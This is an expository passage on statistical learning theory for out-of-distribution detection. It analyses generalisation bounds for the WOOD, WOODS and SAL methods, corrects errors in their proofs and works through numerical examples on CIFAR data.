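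In *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, Foster and Rakhlin (2019) prove a bound for general function classes of about $\sqrt K$ times the largest complexity of any single output, up to logarithmic factors. The bound requires that the loss change little when all the outputs change slightly at once. Cross-entropy meets this condition because changing every logit by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by at most $2\varepsilon$. For multinomial logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy), *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (2017) proves a bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. The difference matters far more for ImageNet, with its thousand classes, than for CIFAR-10, where it is minor.

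### Two events and two directions

Wang and colleagues prove one inequality for the ID sample and one for the outliers, and each may fail with probability $\delta$. The theorem needs both, so the proof only shows that it holds with probability $1-2\delta$.

The inequalities also limit only how far the expected value lies above the sample average, whereas the decomposition contains absolute values and so needs a bound in both directions. The missing direction matters most for the outliers. Their score enters the loss with a minus sign, so the risk is that outliers score lower on average than they did in the training sample.

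Proving all four one-sided inequalities, each with failure probability $\delta/4$, would repair the proof and make the square roots 21% larger at $\delta=0.05$. But there is a way to avoid any loss. The best network $f^*$ does not depend on the sample, so its bracket needs no supremum. Consider the single quantity

$$G=\sup_f\big[\mathcal L(f)-\hat{\mathcal L}(f)\big]+\hat{\mathcal L}(f^*)-\mathcal L(f^*),$$

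which is at least as large as the excess risk. The part with $f^*$ has mean zero, so the mean of $G$ is at most twice the complexity of the losses, half of what WOOD's proof allows. If the cross-entropy has a fixed range $C$, replacing an ID image changes $G$ by at most $2C/N_{\text{in}}$, and replacing an outlier changes it by at most $2\beta/N_{\text{out}}$. One application of McDiarmid's inequality then covers both samples and both directions, with the full $\delta$. (If no network attains the lowest expected loss, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.)

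### The repaired bound in numbers

Let $\mathcal U_k$ be the class of functions that the $k$-th logit can be. With the binary cost matrix and a fixed range $C$ for the cross-entropy, the repairs together give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L(\hat f)-\inf_{f}\mathcal L(f)\le4\sum_{k}\mathfrak R_{N_{\text{in}}}(\mathcal U_k)+\sqrt2\,\beta\sum_k\mathfrak R_{N_{\text{out}}}(\mathcal U_k)+\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{C^2}{N_{\text{in}}}+\frac{\beta^2}{N_{\text{out}}}\Big)\log\frac1\delta}\,.$$

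If we take the printed bound's undefined complexity to be that of the most complex single logit, the printed bound is often larger than this one. The smallest of $K$ probabilities is at most $1/K$, so the printed coefficient $4\sqrt2/m$ always exceeds the $4K$ needed here. For the outliers, the printed coefficient of 16 exceeds $\sqrt2K$ for up to 11 classes. The printed square roots are large enough whenever $1/m-1$ is at least $C$, which is nearly always true of a confident network. So for CIFAR-10 and a loss with a fixed range, the theorem's conclusion usually holds, but only because its constants are so large.

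A numerical example of the repaired bound uses a linear last layer on features that do not depend on the training sample. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and $B=10$, which is enough to give each of ten classes a probability of about 0.79 on its own images. The range of the loss is at most $10\sqrt2+\ln 10$, or about 16.4. The training data are 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the 73,257 SVHN training images as outliers. The remaining parameters are $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

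| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Complexity, ID images | 0.566 |
| Complexity, outliers | 0.017 |
| McDiarmid term | 0.180 |
| Limit on the excess risk | 0.76 |

A network with uniform outputs has a WOOD loss of 2.21, so a limit of 0.76 is informative about the total loss. But Wang and colleagues trained every layer of their network, and a whole deep network has far higher complexity than its last layer.

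Even for the linear layer, the bound does not guarantee detection. Outlier scores are at most 0.9 and are weighted by 0.1, so a network that matched the best one on ID images but gave every outlier a score of zero would have an excess risk of at most 0.09. Any bound above 0.09 is therefore compatible with a detector that misses every outlier. Lowering the bound below 0.09 would require about 70 times as many ID and outlier images.

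The outlier half of the argument is better used by itself, without the factor $\beta$. With the same figures, the expected outlier score is at most 0.17 below the average score on the training outliers, for every network in the class. If that average is 0.88, the expected score is at least 0.71. Markov's inequality, applied to the shortfall from 0.9, then shows that at most 47% of new outliers score 0.5 or less. This guarantee is weak, and 10,000 fresh outliers would give a much better one, but it does concern the detector's errors. It holds only for outliers from the same source as the training outliers. *W-DOE*, a later method based on outlier exposure, starts from the observation that auxiliary outliers often do not fully represent those that occur in practice.

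## A detector trained on unlabelled deployment data: the WOODS bound

A deployed classifier receives the outliers that its detector should catch, but they are unlabelled and mixed with ordinary inputs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) train a detector on this "wild" data in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. They call their method WOODS, for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision"; it is unrelated to WOOD. The WOODS generalisation bound combines McDiarmid's inequality and Rademacher complexity in the usual way, but the limit on missed outliers also contains a factor of $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the OOD share of the wild data.

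Training uses $n$ labelled ID images and $m$ wild inputs, which are independent draws from the mixture

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)P_{\text{in}}+\pi P_{\text{out}} .$$

It minimises the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts, subject to two limits. The detector may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the ID inputs, and the classifier's loss may not exceed a value $\tau$. If the detector has to keep accepting 95% of ID inputs, it can accept fewer wild inputs only by rejecting more of the outliers among them. Nobody has to find out which ones they are. (Other methods, such as *Medix* (2025), first pick likely outliers out of the wild data and train on those.)

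### Why the mixture can stand in for the outliers

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, had already proved that this works for the 0/1 loss. Their argument starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score when both densities are known. For the mixture, the ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

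The left-hand side increases with the ratio on the right, so both rank inputs in the same order. A detector that optimally separates wild data from ID data therefore also optimally separates OOD data from ID data, and training does not require knowing $\pi$. But a small $\pi$ shrinks the differences in the wild-to-ID ratio. At $\pi=0.1$, this ratio is 1.9 for an input ten times as common in OOD data as in ID data, and 0.9 for an input that never occurs in OOD data.

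From this, Blanchard and colleagues derive a bound for finite samples that uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which a class can produce every pattern of decisions. For a class of VC dimension $V$, the excess share of missed outliers is at most a constant times

$$\frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{\frac{V\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{V\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

"Excess" means relative to the best detector in the class that meets the same false-alarm limit. Apart from the factor $1/\pi$, this is the usual rate for minimising one kind of error under a limit on the other. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) show in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* that no method can improve on the rate $\sqrt{V/n}$ by more than logarithmic factors for all distributions, where $n$ is the size of a clean sample from the class whose error training minimises. This holds for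 every detector class of VC dimension 3 or more and for some of lower dimension.

### From wild risk to missed outliers

The 0/1 loss jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. WOODS uses the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ instead (the random signs $\sigma_i$ are a different thing). For a score $s$ that is high on likely outliers, define

$$R_{\text{out}}(s)=\mathbb E_{P_{\text{out}}}\,\sigma(-s(x)),\qquad R_{\text{in}}(s)=\mathbb E_{P_{\text{in}}}\,\sigma(s(x)),\qquad R_{\text{wild}}(s)=\mathbb E_{P_{\text{wild}}}\,\sigma(-s(x)).$$

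These are smooth versions of the share of outliers accepted, the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of wild inputs accepted. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the average of $\sigma(-s(x))$ over ID inputs is $1-R_{\text{in}}(s)$, and therefore

$$R_{\text{wild}}(s)=\pi R_{\text{out}}(s)+(1-\pi)\big(1-R_{\text{in}}(s)\big).$$

Let $R^*_{\text{out}}$ be the lowest OOD risk of any detector that meets the limits, and suppose that some detector $s^*$ attains it with an ID risk of exactly $\alpha$. Every other detector within the limits has an OOD risk of at least $R^*_{\text{out}}$ and accepts at least as many ID inputs. So $s^*$ also has the lowest wild risk, $R^*_{\text{wild}}=\pi R^*_{\text{out}}+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)$. Subtracting this from the identity for $R_{\text{wild}}(s)$ and solving for the excess OOD risk gives

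$$R_{\text{out}}(s)-R^*_{\text{out}}=\frac{\big(R_{\text{wild}}(s)-R^*_{\text{wild}}\big)+(1-\pi)\big(R_{\text{in}}(s)-\alpha\big)}{\pi}.$$

When $\pi=0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the wild risk can thus correspond to an error of 0.1 in the OOD risk. Rejecting slightly too many ID inputs causes a similar problem, because it lowers the wild risk without detecting any more outliers.

This equation is Lemma B.1 in the WOODS paper, apart from a misprint. The printed lemma subtracts $R^*_{\text{out}}$ from the wild risk, while its proof correctly subtracts $R^*_{\text{wild}}$. The printed version also has an inequality sign instead of an equals sign. When $R^*_{\text{out}}$ is at most $1-\alpha$, the printed inequality is true but too loose to be useful. For example, with $\pi=0.1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $R^*_{\text{out}}=0.2$, it bounds the best detector's excess risk by 6.75, although the actual excess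 is zero.

### The best detector has to use up its false alarms

The result can fail without the condition that $s^*$ has an ID risk of exactly $\alpha$. Suppose the class contains only two detectors, with $\alpha=0.05$, $\pi=0.1$ and the 0/1 loss. Detector A rejects no ID inputs and misses 20% of outliers. Detector B rejects 5% of ID inputs and misses 30% of outliers. A is better in both respects, but it accepts 92% of the wild data while B accepts only 88.5%, so training returns B.

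A freely adjustable threshold prevents this. Any detector with a false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ can lower its threshold until the rate reaches $\alpha$, catching more outliers as it does so. Blanchard and colleagues note that this works for many common classes if the ID distribution is continuous, and that randomised decisions work for any distribution. With the sigmoid loss, an adjustable threshold is enough even if the scores take only a few values, because the ID risk changes smoothly with the threshold.

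Katz-Samuels and colleagues give linear scores $\langle w,x\rangle$ without a threshold as an example where the condition holds, but it can fail for such scores. If ID inputs lie between −2 and −1 and outliers between 1 and 2, a larger weight lowers both risks. With weights of up to 5, the best detector has an ID risk of about 0.001, far below an $\alpha$ of 0.05.

The detector trained in practice does have a free threshold if the network's last layer has bias terms. Its score is based on the free energy of the logits, $E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{u_k(x)}$, which is low when some logit is large. Adding a constant to every logit lowers the energy by that constant and leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the threshold can move without affecting classification.

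### Which losses allow the exchange

The identity depends on the sum $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)$ being constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) calls a loss with this property symmetric and also analyses losses without it. Suppose one sample has an OOD share of $\pi$ and the other a smaller share $\pi'$. For a symmetric loss, the average of the two risks is $\pi-\pi'$ times what it would be on clean samples, plus a constant. If 2% of the supposedly clean ID sample were outliers and the wild share were 10%, recovering the clean risk would multiply errors in this average by 12.5 instead of 10. For a loss that is not symmetric, terms that depend on the detector replace the constant, so the best detector for the mixtures may not be the best one for clean data.

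The 0/1, sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric, while the hinge and logistic losses are not. A non-negative symmetric loss can't be convex, so even for a linear detector, training may stop at a local minimum rather than the global minimum the theorem assumes.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested a variant, WOODS-alt, with the hinge losses $\max(1-s,0)$ and $\max(1+s,0)$. These add up to 2 when the score $s$ is between −1 and 1, and to $1+|s|$ elsewhere. The growth outside that range penalises ID images in the wild data for scores far from zero, even on the correct side, so the guarantee does not cover this variant. Yet with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, $\pi=0.1$ and test outliers from the same source as the wild ones, its average FPR95 was 7.8%, compared with 11.5% for WOODS and 18.9% for outlier exposure.

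### Three events and a union bound

Training sees only samples, so it allows a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ on both limits. Let $\hat s$ be the detector it returns and $\hat f$ the classifier. Proposition 3.1 of the paper assumes two classes and states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{out}}(\hat s)\le R^*_{\text{out}}+\frac{c_1}{\pi}(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m),\qquad R_{\text{in}}(\hat s)\le\alpha+c_2\,\varepsilon_n,\qquad R_{\text{cls}}(\hat f)\le\tau+c_3\,\varepsilon_n,$$

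where $R_{\text{cls}}$ is the expected classification loss, $c_1,c_2,c_3$ are unspecified constants, and

$$\varepsilon_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6/\delta)}{k}}+2\,\mathfrak R_k .$$

Here $\mathfrak R_k$ is the largest Rademacher complexity that the scores or the classifier's outputs have on $k$ points from $P_{\text{in}}$ or $P_{\text{wild}}$. (The printed definition has $P_{\text{out}}$ in place of $P_{\text{in}}$, but the proof uses ID samples.)

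The proof needs three sample averages to be close to their expected values for every network in the class: the wild risk, the ID risk and the classification loss. McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation guarantee each of these with probability at least $1-\delta/3$. The union bound adds the failure probabilities, so all three hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. It does not require independence, which matters because the ID risk and the classification loss are computed from the same images. Each guarantee bounds the gap in both directions, so there are six one-sided bounds, which is why a 6 appears in the logarithm.

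Suppose all three events hold, and let $\Delta_n$ and $\Delta_m$ be the largest possible gaps on the ID and wild samples. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. The best detector $s^*$ has an expected ID risk of exactly $\alpha$, so its sample average may be above $\alpha$ by chance. A tolerance of $\Delta_n$ ensures that training doesn't exclude it.
2. Since $s^*$ was available, $\hat s$ has a wild risk on the sample that is no higher. With one gap for each of the two detectors, the expected wild risk of $\hat s$ is at most $R^*_{\text{wild}}+2\Delta_m$.
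3. The ID risk of $\hat s$ on the sample is at most $\alpha+\Delta_n$, so its expected ID risk is at most $\alpha+2\Delta_n$.
4. Inserting both limits into the equation for the excess OOD risk gives

$$R_{\text{out}}(\hat s)-R^*_{\text{out}}\le\frac2\pi\big(\Delta_m+(1-\pi)\Delta_n\big).$$

When the printed proof compares $\hat s$ with $s^*$, it uses the ID risk where it should use the wild risk. The argument works only for the wild risk, because that is what training minimises.

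### What a small OOD share costs

Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the CIFAR training images into 25,000 labelled ID images and 25,000 for the wild data. With 25,000 points in each sample and $\delta=0.05$, the square root in $\varepsilon_k$ is 0.0196. At $\pi=0.1$, the two square roots together contribute 0.39 to the bound on the excess OOD risk. This figure excludes the unknown constant $c_1$ and the complexity terms.

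The four steps show that the constant is harmless. McDiarmid's inequality gives a square-root term of $\sqrt{\log(6/\delta)/(2k)}$, half the printed size, and the final formula then gives a limit of 0.37. The complexity term is more serious. For a linear score with weights of length at most 5 and features of length at most 1, it raises each gap from 0.010 to 0.026 and the limit from 0.37 to 0.97. A limit of 0.97 is nearly vacuous, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.4 million points in each sample.

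Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied $\pi$ in their CIFAR-10 experiments and drew the outliers from 300K Random Images, a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. The table compares the square-root terms, taking $c_1=1$, with the FPR95 measured on held-out images from the same collection. For outlier exposure, they treated the whole wild sample as outliers.

| OOD share $\pi$ | Square-root terms in the bound | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, outlier exposure |
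|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 24.39% | 33.69% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 19.82% | 30.69% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 15.98% | 24.94% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 11.82% | 16.32% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 10.01% | 10.43% |

From the top row to the bottom, the bound's terms shrink twentyfold and the measured FPR95 of WOODS falls by a factor of 2.4. FPR95 includes outliers that even the best detector would miss, so the two columns measure different things. If the best detector misses 10% of outliers, the excess FPR95 of WOODS over that detector is about 14 points at $\pi=0.05$ and 10 points at $\pi=0.1$. Halving $\pi$ therefore raises the excess by a factor of about 1.5, while the bound doubles.

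Outlier exposure does about as well as WOODS on pure outliers but falls behind as $\pi$ shrinks. At $\pi=0.05$, 95% of the images it treats as outliers are ordinary ID images, and it pushes the classifier towards uniform outputs on those too. In WOODS, once the detector has reached its false-alarm limit, these images only add a constant to the wild risk.

Part of the difference between the bound and the measurement comes from how the experiment supplied outliers. The theorem assumes a fixed sample, and 25,000 wild images with $\pi=0.05$ would contain about 1,250 outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues instead drew a new wild batch at every step, taking each image from a pool of about 208,000 outliers with probability $\pi$. Over 50 passes through the ID images, the network trained on about 60,000 outliers, most of them different. The experiment therefore does not test how the bound depends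 on $\pi$ at a fixed sample size.

Blanchard and colleagues did use small fixed samples, and their detector performed worse when $\pi$ was small. On a heart-disease data set with about 50 unlabelled points, the AUROC fell from 0.854 at $\pi=0.5$ to 0.593 at $\pi=0.1$. A detector trained on ID data alone reached 0.793, so ignoring the unlabelled data would have been better at $\pi=0.1$. On a mushroom data set with about 2,000 unlabelled points, which their detector separated almost perfectly, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.995.

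The mushroom result fits a known difference between easy and hard problems. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study learning from one labelled class and an unlabelled mixture. If some classifier in the hypothesis class is perfect, reaching an overall error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $V/\varepsilon$ points in each sample. Otherwise, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best error takes about $V/\varepsilon^2$, even when the mixture share is known. An overall error of $\varepsilon$ can mean that the detector misses a share $\varepsilon/\pi$ of the outliers. So when a perfect detector exists, the share of missed outliers is about $V/(\pi m)$, the VC dimension divided by the number of outliers in the wild sample. The factor $1/\pi$ remains, but it multiplies $V/m$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{V/m}$. CIFAR-10 detectors are not perfect, so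 this can only partly explain why the degradation measured there was mild.

### Wild data do not reveal the miss rate

The bound compares $\hat s$ with the best detector in the class, which misses an unknown number of outliers. One can measure the share missed if the outliers are labelled, but measuring it on wild data requires knowing $\pi$.

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 88% of wild inputs. By the identity, which also holds for the 0/1 loss, it misses a share of

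$$0.95-\frac{0.95-0.88}{\pi}$$

of the outliers. This is 25% if $\pi=0.1$ and 60% if $\pi=0.2$. If every wild input is an outlier, it is 88%. The observed rates are the same in all three cases.

Blanchard and colleagues show that $\pi$ is not identifiable without further assumptions, however much data is collected, because some of the ID-like inputs could always be outliers that resemble ID data. They derive a lower confidence limit for $\pi$ that holds for all distributions and prove that no useful upper limit of this kind exists. The lower limit on $\pi$ gives an upper limit on the $1/\pi$ term in the excess-risk bound. Bounding the miss rate itself would require an upper limit on $\pi$, since a larger $\pi$ means more missed outliers for the same observed rates.

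Even with $\pi$ known, wild data are an inefficient way to test a finished detector. Solving the identity for the OOD risk and applying McDiarmid's inequality to both samples gives an allowance of

$$\frac1\pi\sqrt{\Big(\frac1m+\frac{(1-\pi)^2}{n}\Big)\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}},$$

which is 0.10 for two samples of 25,000 and $\pi=0.1$. The wild sample contains about 2,500 outliers, but 138 labelled ones would give the same allowance. Someone could find that many by labelling about 1,400 randomly chosen wild inputs.

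The mixture formula also assumes that the ID inputs in the wild data have the same distribution as the ID training images. A blurred photograph of a known class breaks this assumption unless we count it as OOD, in which case WOODS learns to reject it. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) keeps the constrained problem but requires ID images to have energies below a margin instead of zero. In a small example with handwritten digits, this change raised classification accuracy on shifted images from 88.1% to 96.5%.

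### The classification limit

The step from expectations to sample averages does not work for the classification loss. In the proposition, the classifier outputs a probability $p$ for one of the two classes, and its loss is $\log(1/p)$ or $\log(1/(1-p))$, depending on the label. Like the cross-entropy in WOOD, this loss is unbounded and so is its slope, but the proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to it and treats it as 1-Lipschitz. The main text mentions a hinge loss at this point, and a hinge term remains in the proof. The argument would have worked for the hinge loss, which is bounded and 1-Lipschitz for outputs between 0 and 1.

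The repairs, as for WOOD, are to set a fixed floor on the probabilities and measure the slope with respect to the logit. That slope is at most 1 here. A floor of $10^{-4}$ gives a range of 9.2, which raises the square-root term for this event from 0.010 to 0.090.

This also matters for outliers, because the proof has to show that the best network stays within the classification limit on the sample. The proposition uses one tolerance for the limits on both classification loss and ID rejection. If the classification loss required a tolerance of 0.090, the detector could reject a further 9% of ID inputs, which at $\pi=0.1$ would add 0.81 to the bound on missed outliers. Using separate tolerances avoids this.

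The restriction to two classes is easier to remove. The detection half of the proof does not involve the number of classes, and the energy is 1-Lipschitz in the logits, so Maurer's inequality bounds the energy's complexity by $\sqrt2$ times the sum of the logits' complexities. WOODS also multiplies the energy by a trainable slope, so bounding the complexity requires bounding that slope too.

### Solving the constrained problem

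The theorem assumes that training solves the constrained problem. Katz-Samuels and colleagues approximate the solution with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for each violated limit and increases the penalty's weight if the violation persists. On their CIFAR data, the ID limit held to within their chosen tolerance of 0.05. This tolerance equals $\alpha$, so it permits an ID risk of 0.10. At $\pi=0.1$, an extra ID risk of 0.05 can correspond to an extra OOD risk of 0.45.

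In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) had more trouble training on a smaller data set of about 8,500 photographs of apple leaves. The weight of the penalty for rejected ID images grew beyond 20, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Training became stable after Shah capped the weight at 5, raised $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1 and slowed the multiplier updates. The higher $\alpha$ doubled the theorem's average false-alarm limit, and a capped penalty may fail to enforce even that limit.

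The detector trained on a wild sample that was about half outliers had an FPR95 of 60% on textures and 86% on cars, while outlier exposure with labelled outliers had 28% and 55%. Neither result contradicts the bound, because the test outliers came from different sources than the training outliers.

### Three hopes for deep networks

Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that the Rademacher complexity of deep networks tends to be trivial because such networks can fit random labels. If the losses have the maximum complexity of 0.5, both gaps are at least 1, and at $\pi=0.1$ the bound on the excess risk is at least 38. They hope that their training keeps the network simpler than that for three reasons: weight decay penalises large weights, the network must also classify well, and training starts from an already trained classifier and uses a small learning rate.

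A bound could account for weight decay through a limit on the size of the weights. But weight decay penalises large weights without setting a fixed limit, and the paper does not calculate a complexity for the trained weights.

The paper describes the effect of joint classification as a conjecture, and the energy score gives a reason to doubt it. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy but leaves its class probabilities unchanged, and a network can add a different amount for each image. A network flexible enough to fit random signs could therefore do so with its energies and still meet the classification limit exactly. If classification does restrict the detector, it must be because the two tasks share features or because of the path that training takes, neither of which appears in the function class.

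Fine-tuning might justify using a smaller class that contains only networks close to the starting point. But the starting point comes from training on CIFAR images, and the class must not depend on the sample. The ID sample and the ID part of the wild data would therefore both need ID images that were not used in that training.

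## Filtering the unlabelled data before training: the SAL and Medix guarantees

Unlike WOODS, which never decides which wild inputs are outliers, SAL ("Separate And Learn") picks out the likely outliers first and then trains an ordinary ID-versus-OOD detector on them. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method and proves one theorem about the filter and another about the detector. The second theorem has to account for some of the selected inputs being ID and for the selected inputs not being independent draws.

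### Scoring wild inputs by their gradients

SAL starts from $n$ labelled ID images and $m$ wild inputs, with an OOD share of $\pi$ as before.

1. Train a classifier on the ID images. Compute the gradient of its loss for each image, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and average these gradients. The average is the reference gradient.
2. For each wild input, compute the same gradient, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtract the reference gradient.
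3. Find the unit vector $v$ that maximises the sum of the squared projections of these differences. The score $\tau_i$ of wild input $i$ is its squared projection onto $v$.
4. Select every wild input with $\tau_i>T$ as a candidate outlier. Then train a binary detector to separate the candidates from the labelled ID images, using the sigmoid loss.

The threshold $T$ can be set so that, for example, 95% of ID images score below it. The scores separate ID images from outliers because a smooth, non-negative loss can have a large gradient only where the loss is large. A well-trained classifier has a low loss on most ID images, so their gradients are small. Outliers tend to have larger gradients, and $v$ points in the direction that many of them share.

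### The theorem about the filter

Let $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}$ be the fraction of wild ID inputs that the filter wrongly selects, and $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ the fraction of wild outliers that it fails to select. The theorem uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R^*$ | Lowest expected ID loss of any classifier in the class |
| $\beta$ | Smoothness: moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes any gradient by at most $\beta r$ |
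| $M$, $\tau_{\max}$ | Upper limits on the classification loss and on the score |
| $d$ | Number of parameters of the classifier |
| $\zeta$ | Minimum distance between the mean gradients on ID and wild data, for every classifier whose ID risk is below some level above $R^*$ |
| $\eta$ | A number between 0 and 1 for which $(1-\eta)^2\zeta^2>8\beta R^*$ |
| $D$ | $0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2-8\beta R^*$ |

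If $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with probability at least 0.9

$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}\le\frac{8\beta R^*}{T}+O\!\left(\frac{\beta M}{T}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac dn}+\sqrt{\tfrac d{(1-\pi)m}}\Big)\right),$$

$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}\le q(T)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-T/\tau_{\max}}\Big(\frac{\beta M}{\pi}\sqrt{\tfrac dn}+\frac{\max\{\beta M\sqrt d,\,D/\pi\}}{\pi\sqrt{(1-\pi)m}}\Big)\right),\qquad q(T)=\frac{\max\{0,\,1-D/\pi\}}{1-T/\tau_{\max}} .$$

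Both main terms come from Markov's inequality. Apart from sampling error, the wild ID inputs have an average score of at most $8\beta R^*$, so at most a fraction $8\beta R^*/T$ of them can score above $T$. The proof also shows that the outliers have a high average score, so few of them can score below $T$.

Du and colleagues bound the sampling errors with a covering argument instead of Rademacher complexity. They assume that the parameters lie in a ball of fixed radius and cover the ball with finitely many points, so that every parameter vector is close to one of them. Nearby parameters give nearly equal losses, so it is enough to control the gap at the covering points. The number of points grows exponentially with $d$, so its logarithm grows in proportion to $d$. Dudley's entropy integral combines coverings at different scales and bounds the mean of the largest gap by a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.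 McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far the largest gap exceeds its mean, as in the general theorem. Its conditions hold because the fixed ball and the smoothness give a limit $M$ for every classifier and input. WOOD's proof lacked such a limit. The printed square-root term is twice as large as necessary, but the bound is still valid.

Counting parameters makes the bound large for a network. The experiments use a Wide ResNet with about 2.2 million parameters and 25,000 labelled images, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 9.4 before any constants.

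### A missing division

The outlier half of the theorem contains an error. The proof divides each score by $\tau_{\max}$ because Markov's inequality requires a quantity between 0 and 1. But it does not divide the average score by $\tau_{\max}$, so it uses $D/\pi$ instead of $D/(\pi\tau_{\max})$.

Multiplying the classification loss by a constant $c$ multiplies every score, as well as $T$ and $\tau_{\max}$, by $c^2$, so the filter selects exactly the same inputs. But $D$ also grows by a factor of $c^2$ while $\pi$ stays the same, so the printed $q(T)$ is zero for a large enough $c$. With enough data, the theorem would then guarantee that the filter catches every outlier, however little the outliers differ from ID data.

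With the division restored, the main term is

$$\frac{1-D/(\pi\tau_{\max})}{1-T/\tau_{\max}} .$$

This is always large when outliers are rare. If no gradient is longer than $G$, a score can be as high as $4G^2$ (the paper has $2G^2$, another error). Wild data differ from ID data only in their outliers, so the two mean gradients are at most $2\pi G$ apart and $\zeta\le2\pi G$. So $D/(\pi\tau_{\max})$ is at most $0.98\pi$. At $\pi=0.1$, the corrected theorem therefore cannot rule out that the filter misses 90% of the outliers.

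Part of this weakness is avoidable. The proof bounds the average wild score from below by the square of the average projection, and the many ID inputs with projections near zero lower that average. Squaring the average over the outliers alone would improve the bound by a factor of $1/\pi$. Even then, Markov's inequality gives a small bound on the miss rate only if the average outlier score is close to the maximum, $\tau_{\max}$. If the average is 60% of $\tau_{\max}$ and the threshold is 10% of it, the bound is 44%.

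Du and colleagues also show that $q(T)$ is zero when $\zeta$ is at least $2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*}+1.011\sqrt\pi$. They treat $R^*$ as zero and report that measured values of $\zeta$ easily meet this condition. At $\pi=0.5$, for instance, $\zeta$ is 2.49 and the required value is 0.71. This check has the same problem, since multiplying the loss by ten would multiply $\zeta$ by ten.

### Why the selected inputs are not independent

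The second theorem concerns a detector trained on the candidates. The usual proof does not apply to them because whether the filter selects an input depends on $v$, which depends on all the wild inputs.

Suppose that 51 outliers have gradients of length 1 in one direction, 50 have gradients of length 1 at right angles to it, and all other differences are zero. Then $v$ points in the first direction, and the filter selects those 51 outliers. Replacing one of them with an outlier of the second kind turns $v$ by 90 degrees, so the filter selects the 51 outliers of the second kind instead. Applying McDiarmid's inequality would require the average loss on the candidates to change by at most $1/51$ of the loss range, but every candidate has changed.

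One could compute $v$ and $T$ from half of the wild data and filter only the other half. Given the first half, the filter is fixed, and the selected inputs are independent draws from the wild distribution restricted to inputs that pass the filter. This distribution still differs from $P_{\text{out}}$, because it includes some ID inputs and over-represents outliers with high scores.

The proof of Du and colleagues avoids both problems by applying uniform convergence before any selection. The true outliers in the wild sample, selected or not, are independent draws from $P_{\text{out}}$. Nobody knows which inputs they are, but the proof only requires that they exist, as with a ghost sample. The covering argument and McDiarmid's inequality show that every detector's average loss on these outliers is close to its expected loss. The proof then compares the true outliers with the candidates by counting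 the inputs that are in only one of the two sets. This comparison holds for any selection rule and every detector, so it requires no independence. Its drawback is that it treats each filtering mistake as if it did the greatest possible damage.

### From filtering errors to the detector's risk

Let $R(g)$ be the detector's expected loss on ID inputs plus its expected loss on outliers, and let $L$ be an upper limit on the loss of a single input. The detector has $d'$ parameters, and $T'$ stands for $T/(1+T)$. The theorem states that, with probability at least 0.89, the trained detector $\hat g$ satisfies

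$$R(\hat g)\le\min_g R(g)+\frac{3.5\,L\,q(T)}{1-q(T)}+\frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta R^*}{\pi(1-q(T))\,T}+O\!\left(\frac{L\max\{\beta M\sqrt d,\sqrt{d'},D\}}{\min\{\pi,D\}\,T'}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\pi\sqrt{(1-\pi)m}}\Big)\right).$$

The term with $q(T)$ accounts for the outliers that the filter missed. The next term accounts for ID inputs among the candidates. It contains $(1-\pi)/\pi$ because, when $\pi$ is small, even a small fraction of the ID inputs can make up a large share of the candidates. Both terms are proportional to $L$, which is 1 for the sigmoid loss. With the corrected value of $q(T)$ at $\pi=0.1$, the missed-outlier term alone exceeds 30, while $R(g)$ cannot exceed 2.

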